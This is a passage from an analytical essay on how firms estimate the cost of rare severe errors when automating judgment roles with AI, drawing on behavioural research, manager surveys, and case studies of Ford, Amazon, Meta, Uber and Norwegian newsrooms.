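Much of the difference came from small samples. Someone who tries the gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) later reviewed the research and confirmed that the two ways of learning lead to different choices, though the average difference was smaller than in the first experiment.

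A manager who watches an AI work for a year has a 78% chance of seeing no severe error, and so is in the position of the second group. A written estimate in the business case would put the manager in the position of the first. The experiment doesn't prove that managers behave like students playing for small sums, but small samples are a bigger problem for managers because they can't repeat the year to see more outcomes.

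People can also learn the wrong lesson from a near miss. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked participants whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might disable it. Those who knew the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed felt safer and were more willing to drive on, even though their estimate of the danger was the same as everyone else's.

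Other people's judgments may reinforce this. *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, 2011) describes a related experiment in which participants, including NASA staff, rated a manager who had skipped checks before launching a spacecraft. They rated the manager about as highly when the mission survived a fault only by luck as when no fault appeared, but lower when the same fault destroyed the mission.

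After a near miss, the invented firm's managers may therefore become more confident that the system works, even though near misses are the best early evidence that the error rate is too high. The firm could instead record the near miss as a failure by the AI when it next calculates the project's risk charge.

### What managers say about AI

The best direct evidence on AI comes from *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (2019), a randomised experiment in which Lee, Larsen and colleagues surveyed 1,245 managers at US businesses with at least 50 employees in health care, transport and retail. Every manager read a short introduction to AI. One group then read that businesses should think about safety, bias, privacy and how well they can explain AI decisions. Four other groups read about a law or regulator instead.

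The managers then gave the number of business processes in which they would adopt AI in the following year, which averaged about 3.4. Reading about a proposed general law on algorithms reduced that number by 0.55, or about 16%.

Another group of managers read a reminder that careless use of AI could already make a company liable for harm, and that employment and civil rights laws applied to decisions made with AI. This reduced planned adoption by slightly more than the proposed law did, though the difference between the two could be chance. The reminder did not change the managers' legal position. Lee and colleagues suggest that the managers had not been thinking much about existing law and were unsure how it applied to AI.

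This suggests that many managers don't fully count liability until someone mentions it, but it doesn't show that their first answer was wrong. Reading a paragraph about lawsuits could just as well make people give liability too much weight for a few minutes, and the average participant finished the whole survey in about seven minutes.

The managers also didn't plan to spend significantly less on AI. The proposed law raised the share of the AI budget for developing a strategy by three percentage points, mostly at the expense of training staff and buying software. Information about regulation also made managers consider safety, privacy, bias and transparency more important, according to the published version of the study, *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024).

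Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?*, the researchers' summary, notes that they measured intentions, not behaviour. The participants came from an online survey panel, and only about a third were men. The survey dates from August 2019, before the AI systems that can now read a file and decide a case. On average, the managers expected to employ slightly more people after adopting AI, so they probably weren't thinking of replacing human reviewers.

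### Surveys of losses and abandoned projects

More recent surveys ask companies what has already gone wrong. Most come from firms that sell advice or technology, and their results differ widely.

EY, an accounting and consulting firm that sells advice on managing AI, questioned 975 senior executives at large companies for its 2025 Responsible AI Pulse survey. It reported that 99% of the companies had lost money because of AI-related risks, 64% had lost more than $1m, and the average loss was about $4.4m. The most common problems included breaking AI regulations, setbacks to sustainability goals and biased results, so a company could report a loss even if its AI had never made a severe error.

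*The State of AI*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey that year, found far fewer problems. About half of the respondents whose organisations used AI reported at least one bad consequence, and nearly a third reported one from inaccurate output. The gap may exist partly because EY surveyed only executives at large companies. The format of the questions may also have contributed, because people recall more losses when they choose from a long list.

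The invented firm cannot tell from either survey how heavy the tail of losses is. An average of $4.4m could mean that most companies lost a few million dollars each, or that most lost about $1m and one in 60 lost $200m. The second is far more dangerous for a firm without much capital.

A survey could separate the two if it published the largest losses as well as the average. One year of data from EY's 975 companies covers as many company-years as a single firm would accumulate in almost a thousand years. If each company had a one-in-40 chance of a $200m loss each year, about 24 of them would suffer one in a typical year. Some would have good reasons not to admit it, especially during a lawsuit, but even a few honest answers would provide more information than any one firm could get from its own history.

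There is less evidence on budgets. Infosys surveyed about 1,500 executives for *Responsible Enterprise AI in the Agentic Era* (2025). It found that 95% had experienced an AI-related incident in the previous two years, and that companies thought they were spending about 30% too little on using AI responsibly. Infosys sells AI services, so it would benefit if they spent more. The answer suggests that executives know of risks their budgets don't reflect, but it doesn't show how they arrived at 30%.

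S&P Global Market Intelligence, which sells market research, surveyed about 1,000 companies in North America and Europe in 2025 and found that 42% had abandoned most of their AI projects, up from 17% a year earlier. The main obstacles included cost, data privacy and security, which mostly arise while a firm is building a system. A firm that gives up because the software is too expensive may not have considered what happens if the software works well for four years and then approves a $20m fraud.

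A survey would be more useful if researchers asked for the business case for an automated judgment role and recorded whether it includes a figure for severe errors, who supplied that figure, and whether anyone's bonus depends on it.

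## What firms did: Ford, Amazon, Meta and Uber

Without such a survey, the best evidence comes from individual companies. Ford, Amazon, Meta and Uber all came to rely more on automated systems. Ford and Uber later added people, Amazon reportedly tightened its reviews, and Meta is still removing human reviewers. Bergens Tidende, a Norwegian newspaper, kept its human checks from the start.

| | What the company changed | Public figure for the saving | Public estimate of rare losses | Human checks afterwards |
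|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Relied more on automated quality systems | None known | None known | Hired 350 experienced engineers |
| Amazon | Encouraged engineers to use AI tools | None known | None known | Reportedly stricter for critical systems |
| Meta | Gave AI much of its risk review and moderation | "Billions", from unnamed sources | None known | Still shrinking |
| Uber | Cut test-car crews from two people to one | None known | None known | Restored the second person |
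| Bergens Tidende | Let AI summarise finished stories | A few minutes per story, by an editor's estimate | None known | Never removed |

### Ford

Kumar Galhotra, Ford's chief operating officer, said the company had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*. Charles Poon, who runs hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought that AI would produce a high-quality car once it had the design requirements. He also said that Ford had paid too little attention to its most experienced engineers. Their accounts are less dramatic than the headlines, which suggest that Ford replaced engineers with AI and had to hire them back.

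Over three years Ford hired 350 such engineers, some former employees and others from suppliers. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that they train younger staff, reprogram AI tools and run compulsory weekly reviews to find weak points in a design before it reaches the factory. Ford therefore added people mainly to judge designs. It also kept its automated inspection, including a system that uses more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants to check things like hose and electrical connections, and alerts a worker when it finds a fault.

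The sums at stake were large. Rogelberg puts the cost of recalls at $4.8bn a year by mid-2024. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in Ford's annual accounts, covers warranty repairs and recalls together:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated future cost at the start of the year | $11.50bn | $14.03bn |
| Payments during the year | $5.83bn | $5.73bn |
| Added for new warranties | $6.29bn | $6.71bn |

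Ford's estimate of future costs rose by $2.53bn during 2024. New warranties added $0.46bn more than Ford paid out, and the other $2.07bn came from adjustments, presumably mostly from Ford raising its estimates for vehicles already on the road. If so, the estimate at the start of the year was almost a fifth too low, even though Ford has far more claims to learn from than a firm with one severe error every four years.

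A carmaker records the expected cost of a warranty when it sells the car, so poor quality reduces Ford's profits fairly quickly, which may be one reason its managers acted. A lender can't record the expected cost of lawsuits over its AI's future errors in the same way. Ford paid most of the cost of its poor quality, though suppliers reimburse some of it and owners lose time while their cars are in the workshop.

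Ford hasn't published how much automation saved it, but the engineers probably cost little compared with the repairs. If each costs $200,000 a year, all 350 cost $70m, which a 1.2% cut in warranty and recall payments would cover.

These figures don't show how much of the cost automation caused. Much of the money goes on vehicles that Ford designed years ago, and Galhotra calls recalls a "lagging indicator". Warranty claims also cover suppliers' faulty parts and mistakes by human designers and assembly workers. By July 2025 Ford had issued 90 recalls that year, a record for any carmaker, but looking harder for faults can also increase a company's recalls.

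One of those recalls covered nearly 700,000 vehicles at an estimated cost of $570m, or about $800 each. A fault in a manufactured product repeats in every copy whether a person or a machine missed it, so human review doesn't always protect a firm from correlated failures.

The evidence for Ford's recovery has similar limits. Ford (2026) says it rose from 15th place in 2023 to first among mainstream brands in the market researcher JD Power's 2026 survey of new-car quality. It had been tenth in 2025. JD Power's *Connectivity Problems Hamper Major Improvements in New-Vehicle Quality* (2026) found that quality had improved across the industry, but a general improvement wouldn't by itself move one brand from tenth to first. The engineers and the cameras are both plausible causes.

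The survey covers only the first three months of ownership, so it can't detect a part that fails after four years. In June 2026 Ford was still the most recalled carmaker in the United States. OpenCapital's *Product Warranty Accrual Preexisting Increase Decrease*, a page from a financial data service, shows that Ford lowered its estimate for existing warranties by $189m in the first quarter of 2026, after raising it by $356m a year before. This may be an early sign that older vehicles are costing Ford less than it expected, but one quarter is too short to establish a trend.

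Most of Ford's quality problems were also common enough for the company to count. Its case is good evidence that experienced people can help reduce ordinary faults, but much weaker evidence about errors that happen once in millions of decisions.

### Amazon

Deciding whether a software change is safe to release is a judgment role, and at Amazon a bad change can stop millions of people from shopping. Amazon's retail site had four serious incidents in one week in early March 2026. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that Amazon lost 120,000 orders in an incident on 2 March, when customers were given wrong delivery times. It reportedly lost 6.3 million orders in another incident on 5 March.

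If each lost order cost Amazon $5 in profit, the two outages cost it about $32m, less the profit from customers who came back to buy later. The merchants who sell through its site presumably bore some of the loss too.

Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI and blames its systems for letting one team's mistake spread too far. It doesn't say which incident this was. That matters because Amazon lost more than 50 times as many orders in the second outage as in the first.

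An internal meeting document seems to conflict with Amazon's statement, but they could both be true because the document described several months and the statement covers about a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an early version of the document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

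They also differ over what counts as an AI failure. Amazon attributes the wiki incident to user error. But when a person makes the final decision, bad advice from an AI does harm only if the person follows it. A firm that recorded every such case as human error would conclude that its AI never fails. For a business case, it should instead compare how often its staff make severe errors with the AI's advice and how often they made them without it.

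The reported response was a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, including ordering and payments. Changes to these systems needed extra approvals and fuller documentation, and had to pass automated checks. A senior executive, Dave Treadwell, called this "controlled friction".

Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, also cites a report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denies this, saying it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. In the reset, Amazon reportedly chose what to review by how much a mistake could cost rather than by whether AI was involved, which makes sense because a checkout failure is equally expensive either way.

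Amazon's cloud-computing business, which had no part in the March outages, made a similar change after an incident involving an AI coding tool. Amazon says it now requires a second engineer's review before anyone gets access to live systems. It blames the incident on badly configured access controls and says customers were little affected. If that is right, the company treated something close to a near miss as a warning, which people often fail to do.

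Nobody outside Amazon knows how much it saved by using AI, and its job cuts are a poor guide. The company cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had predicted that AI would let Amazon employ fewer people, but he later attributed the October cuts to company culture. There is no public evidence that the cuts caused the outages.

Large websites had outages long before engineers used AI. To find out whether AI made each software change more likely to cause an outage, Amazon would have to compare serious incidents per change before and after its engineers adopted the tools. If AI doubled the number of changes and left the risk of each one the same, outages would still double.

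Amazon has since described the problem of rewarding people for what is easy to count. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo to the company's engineers, Terkowitz (2026) says it is best to judge them by long-term outcomes, but that these can be delayed, difficult to measure and hard to separate from other trends. Some teams have therefore counted AI use or code changes instead. Terkowitz calls such measures "deeply flawed" but adds that they have so far tracked useful results well.

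### Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has gone further in replacing human judgment. Its staff used to assess almost every new feature before release for risks to privacy, children and public debate. In 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported, based on internal documents, that the company would soon automate up to 90% of these assessments.

Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision, which lists risks and requirements. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. People review a project if it involves new risks or the team asks for feedback.

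Meta says it automates only low-risk decisions, keeps human experts for new and complex questions, and audits the automated decisions. The documents show that it was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. A feature in one of these areas can still be low-risk, so the documents don't disprove Meta's claim, but Meta has to be very good at telling low-risk cases from high-risk ones.

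The questionnaire is a weak point because the people who fill it in want the product approved. According to Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts. Meta also evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. A team that describes its project as routine gets approval sooner, and the AI, however accurate, can't assess risks the team doesn't mention.

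These reviews are partly a legal duty. NPR traces them to Meta's 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. A 2019 settlement with a $5bn penalty tightened the terms and required the company to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch. This doesn't necessarily mean that a person must do the review, so Meta may well be allowed to automate it. The larger legal risk is probably that an automated review misses a serious problem and the FTC treats the review as inadequate.

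The penalty gives a rough idea of how severe an error can be, though it was for more than one bad decision. Meta hasn't said how much it saves by automating its risk reviews. If it saved $100m a year, one extra $5bn penalty every 50 years would cancel the saving. That calculation leaves out harm to users, most of which they would bear themselves.

Meta's other change is to how it moderates users' posts. In March 2026 it said it would rely less on outside moderation companies and more on AI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). By June, language models had taken over half of the review requests that people used to handle, and Meta planned for AI to handle nine out of ten for some types of content by the end of the year. These figures come from the Financial Times, as summarised in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation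 instead of human reviewers*.

Unnamed sources estimated the savings at billions of dollars and said Meta mainly wanted to help pay for its investment in AI. Meta denies this and says that quality is the reason. In its internal tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people on average and found 10% more violations.

If Meta saved $2bn a year, automation would become unprofitable only if it led to an extra $5bn penalty every two and a half years. Meta could therefore be right that AI moderation is profitable even if it makes severe errors more common, because users harmed by a missed threat usually can't make the company compensate them.

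The test results don't show whether severe errors have become more common. An AI could make 870 mistakes where human reviewers make 1,000 and still do more harm if it misses two credible threats of violence and the reviewers miss only one. Some employees say that Meta is moving too fast, that the models have blocked harmless posts, and that the company can't measure the models' performance well enough. Meta rejects the criticism.

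The test results could also be out of date. Meta reportedly used Google's Gemini for moderation, then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. If the 13% came from Gemini, Meta would need to repeat the test.

### Uber

Uber's case is much better documented because federal investigators examined the company after a fatal crash. Its driverless-car unit used to test each car with two employees on board. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop from the passenger seat. In September and October 2017, after installing a tablet that made recording easier, Uber gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel.

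Uber told the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, that going from two operators to one in each test car let it run more cars (NTSB, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). In principle, the same staff could now run twice as many.

On 18 March 2018, about five months later, one of the cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

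The tablet simplified the note-taking but couldn't watch the road, so Uber had not replaced the second operator with an AI reviewer. A person in the passenger seat could have spotted the pedestrian or told the remaining operator to put the phone away. That operator also had more to do than before, and had to look away from the road now and then to use the tablet.

The crash had several other causes:

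- The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated system as the probable cause.
- Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, because its radar could interfere with Uber's own. Simulations by the manufacturer, Volvo, suggest that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.
- Uber's software waited one second before braking hard in an emergency, to avoid reacting to false alarms. It also didn't brake hard just to soften a crash it couldn't avoid.
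- Supervisors rarely watched the videos from the cameras that filmed operators.
- The pedestrian was crossing away from a crosswalk and had taken drugs that can impair judgment, and Arizona supervised the tests too loosely.

The crash had so many causes that nobody can be sure a second operator would have saved her. But removing a check is more dangerous when other checks are already missing. Suppose the driver, the second operator and the factory brakes would each independently miss one hazard in ten. All three would miss the same hazard only once in 1,000. A manager who approves removing the second operator and the brakes in separate decisions may see each as a modest loss of safety, but together they make a missed hazard 100 times as likely.

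Uber had some evidence that operators weren't paying attention. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 breaking its phone rules, retrained nine and dismissed nine. It usually checked the videos only after someone had reported a problem, so the true number was probably higher. Each car also carried only one person, so no colleague could report violations. The NTSB adds that people become worse at noticing an automated system's failures as the failures become rarer, much as reviewers miss a larger share of the rarest targets.

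Uber's test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times. By the rule of three, even 50,000 trips without a death would rule out only rates above about one death in 17,000 trips. Many of those trips presumably also had a second operator on board, which makes them even weaker evidence of how well one operator could do alone.

Uber had no operational safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan for its road tests. The NTSB found Uber's procedures for assessing risk inadequate. These failings are strong evidence that Uber didn't properly weigh the danger of removing the second operator, although someone there could have estimated it privately.

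The pedestrian bore most of the loss. The operator lost her job and, in 2023, pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The company stopped testing on public roads for nine months and closed its Tempe site, which had 254 operators and 40 cars, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in every car again. It also left the factory automatic braking on and installed a camera that warns drivers who look away from the road. The cars could drive only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 miles an hour. Uber had used one-person crews to run more cars for about five months, and then had none on public roads for nine months.

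### Norwegian newsrooms

Some Norwegian news organisations have used AI to summarise articles since 2023 and still have people check the summaries. In *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) asked three of them what the checks cost. Trattner runs a research centre that two of the three help to fund, and is preparing a grant application with the third.

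VG, the country's largest newspaper, publishes about 200 new articles a day. An AI suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each one, and a second AI checks the suggestions. In October 2026, the second AI rejected about one in six suggestions across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist checks the rest, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. OpenAI has published VG's description of another of the newspaper's AI tools, for which a person must also review every suggestion.

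At Bergens Tidende, a regional newspaper, AI may not write stories but does write a short version of each finished one. Jan Stian Vold, its development editor, gave Trattner these estimates:

| Task | Time per story |
|---|---|
| Reporter writes the short version by hand | 3 to 5 minutes |
| Reporter checks the AI's version | A few seconds to 2 minutes |
| Editor checks it too | 1 to 2 minutes |

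The paper publishes 15 to 20 of its own stories a day. If an editor would also check a version written by a person, the AI saves the paper's reporters between 15 minutes and an hour and 40 minutes a day in total.

Dropping both checks would save at most another 80 minutes a day, or about $29,000 a year at $60 an hour. One extra $300,000 libel case every ten years would cancel that saving. The newspaper has apparently never done this calculation, and none of the three organisations had measured what its checks cost.

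Vold guesses that about one short version in ten needs a correction, usually for clumsy grammar or a missed point. As far as the paper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way. At this pace it publishes about 6,400 stories a year, so a year without a critical mistake would rule out only mistake rates above 1 in 2,100.

AI can still make strange mistakes in Norwegian newsrooms. The newsletter News Machines describes errors by VGX, an experimental AI product at VG. It named the Swedish king as Norway's head of state, treated a minor Swedish celebrity as breaking news and included its internal reasoning in a published summary. These errors are more embarrassing than costly for a newspaper. The better record at Bergens Tidende may come from the human checks or from the much narrower task, and Trattner can't separate the two effects.

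The checks are quick because the reporter has just written the story and knows what the summary should contain. The invented firm's reviewers don't have that advantage. A lender whose staff interview applicants anyway might be able to check an AI's summary of the interview in seconds. The newsrooms are therefore good evidence that firms can afford to check everything when the checker already knows the case, but they aren't evidence that firms can afford it in other cases.

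### Which cases become public

These companies are not a fair sample of firms that automate. The Ford and Amazon cases are well known partly because something went wrong, and the Uber case because someone died. Journalists have little reason to write about an AI that approves loans for ten years without a disaster.

This can make severe errors look far more common than they are. Suppose 1,000 firms like the invented one automate in the same year. About 221 of them will have at least one severe error in the first 12 months. If half of those firms make the news and only one in 100 of the others does, the public will hear of about 118 firms, 93% of which had a severe error, compared with 22% of all 1,000. About 95 of the 1,000 would have had a severe error with human reviewers too, but a $20m loss at a bank that kept its loan officers is much less newsworthy.

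Some failures also stay hidden, which makes automation look safer than it is. A firm may settle a claim privately, or discover only years later, if at all, that its AI approved a forged application.

Databases of AI incidents don't solve this. Most of their material comes from the news, so a count of their entries is partly a count of news articles. For example, software wrote the OECD database entry *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* from five news stories, all dated 25 June 2026. The entry classifies Meta's moderation as a hazard because nobody had documented any actual harm. But the software labelled one of the five stories an incident and another background, although all five were about the same change.

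Cases also become simpler as people retell them. Wharton's commentary *Governing AI Agents* states as fact that Amazon introduced senior-engineer reviews for AI-assisted changes, which Amazon denies. It recommends that other firms adopt such reviews. The advice may be good, but the Amazon case supports it less than readers would think.

The companies supplying the facts also have an interest in how they present them. Amazon sells AI tools, so it has a reason not to blame them for an outage. Ford's account of its experienced engineers' expertise makes its current managers look good, because they hired those engineers.

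The lack of a published estimate is also weak evidence that a company never made one. Ford, Amazon and Meta employ many risk analysts, and generally don't have to publish their estimates of what an automated decision might cost. They have a good reason not to, since a plaintiff's lawyer could use an estimate as Ford's critics used the Pinto memo. Outsiders usually see such documents only if an employee leaks them, as at Meta, or if a court or investigator demands them. US law bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in damages suits over an accident, which may make companies a little more willing to tell NTSB investigators what they knew.
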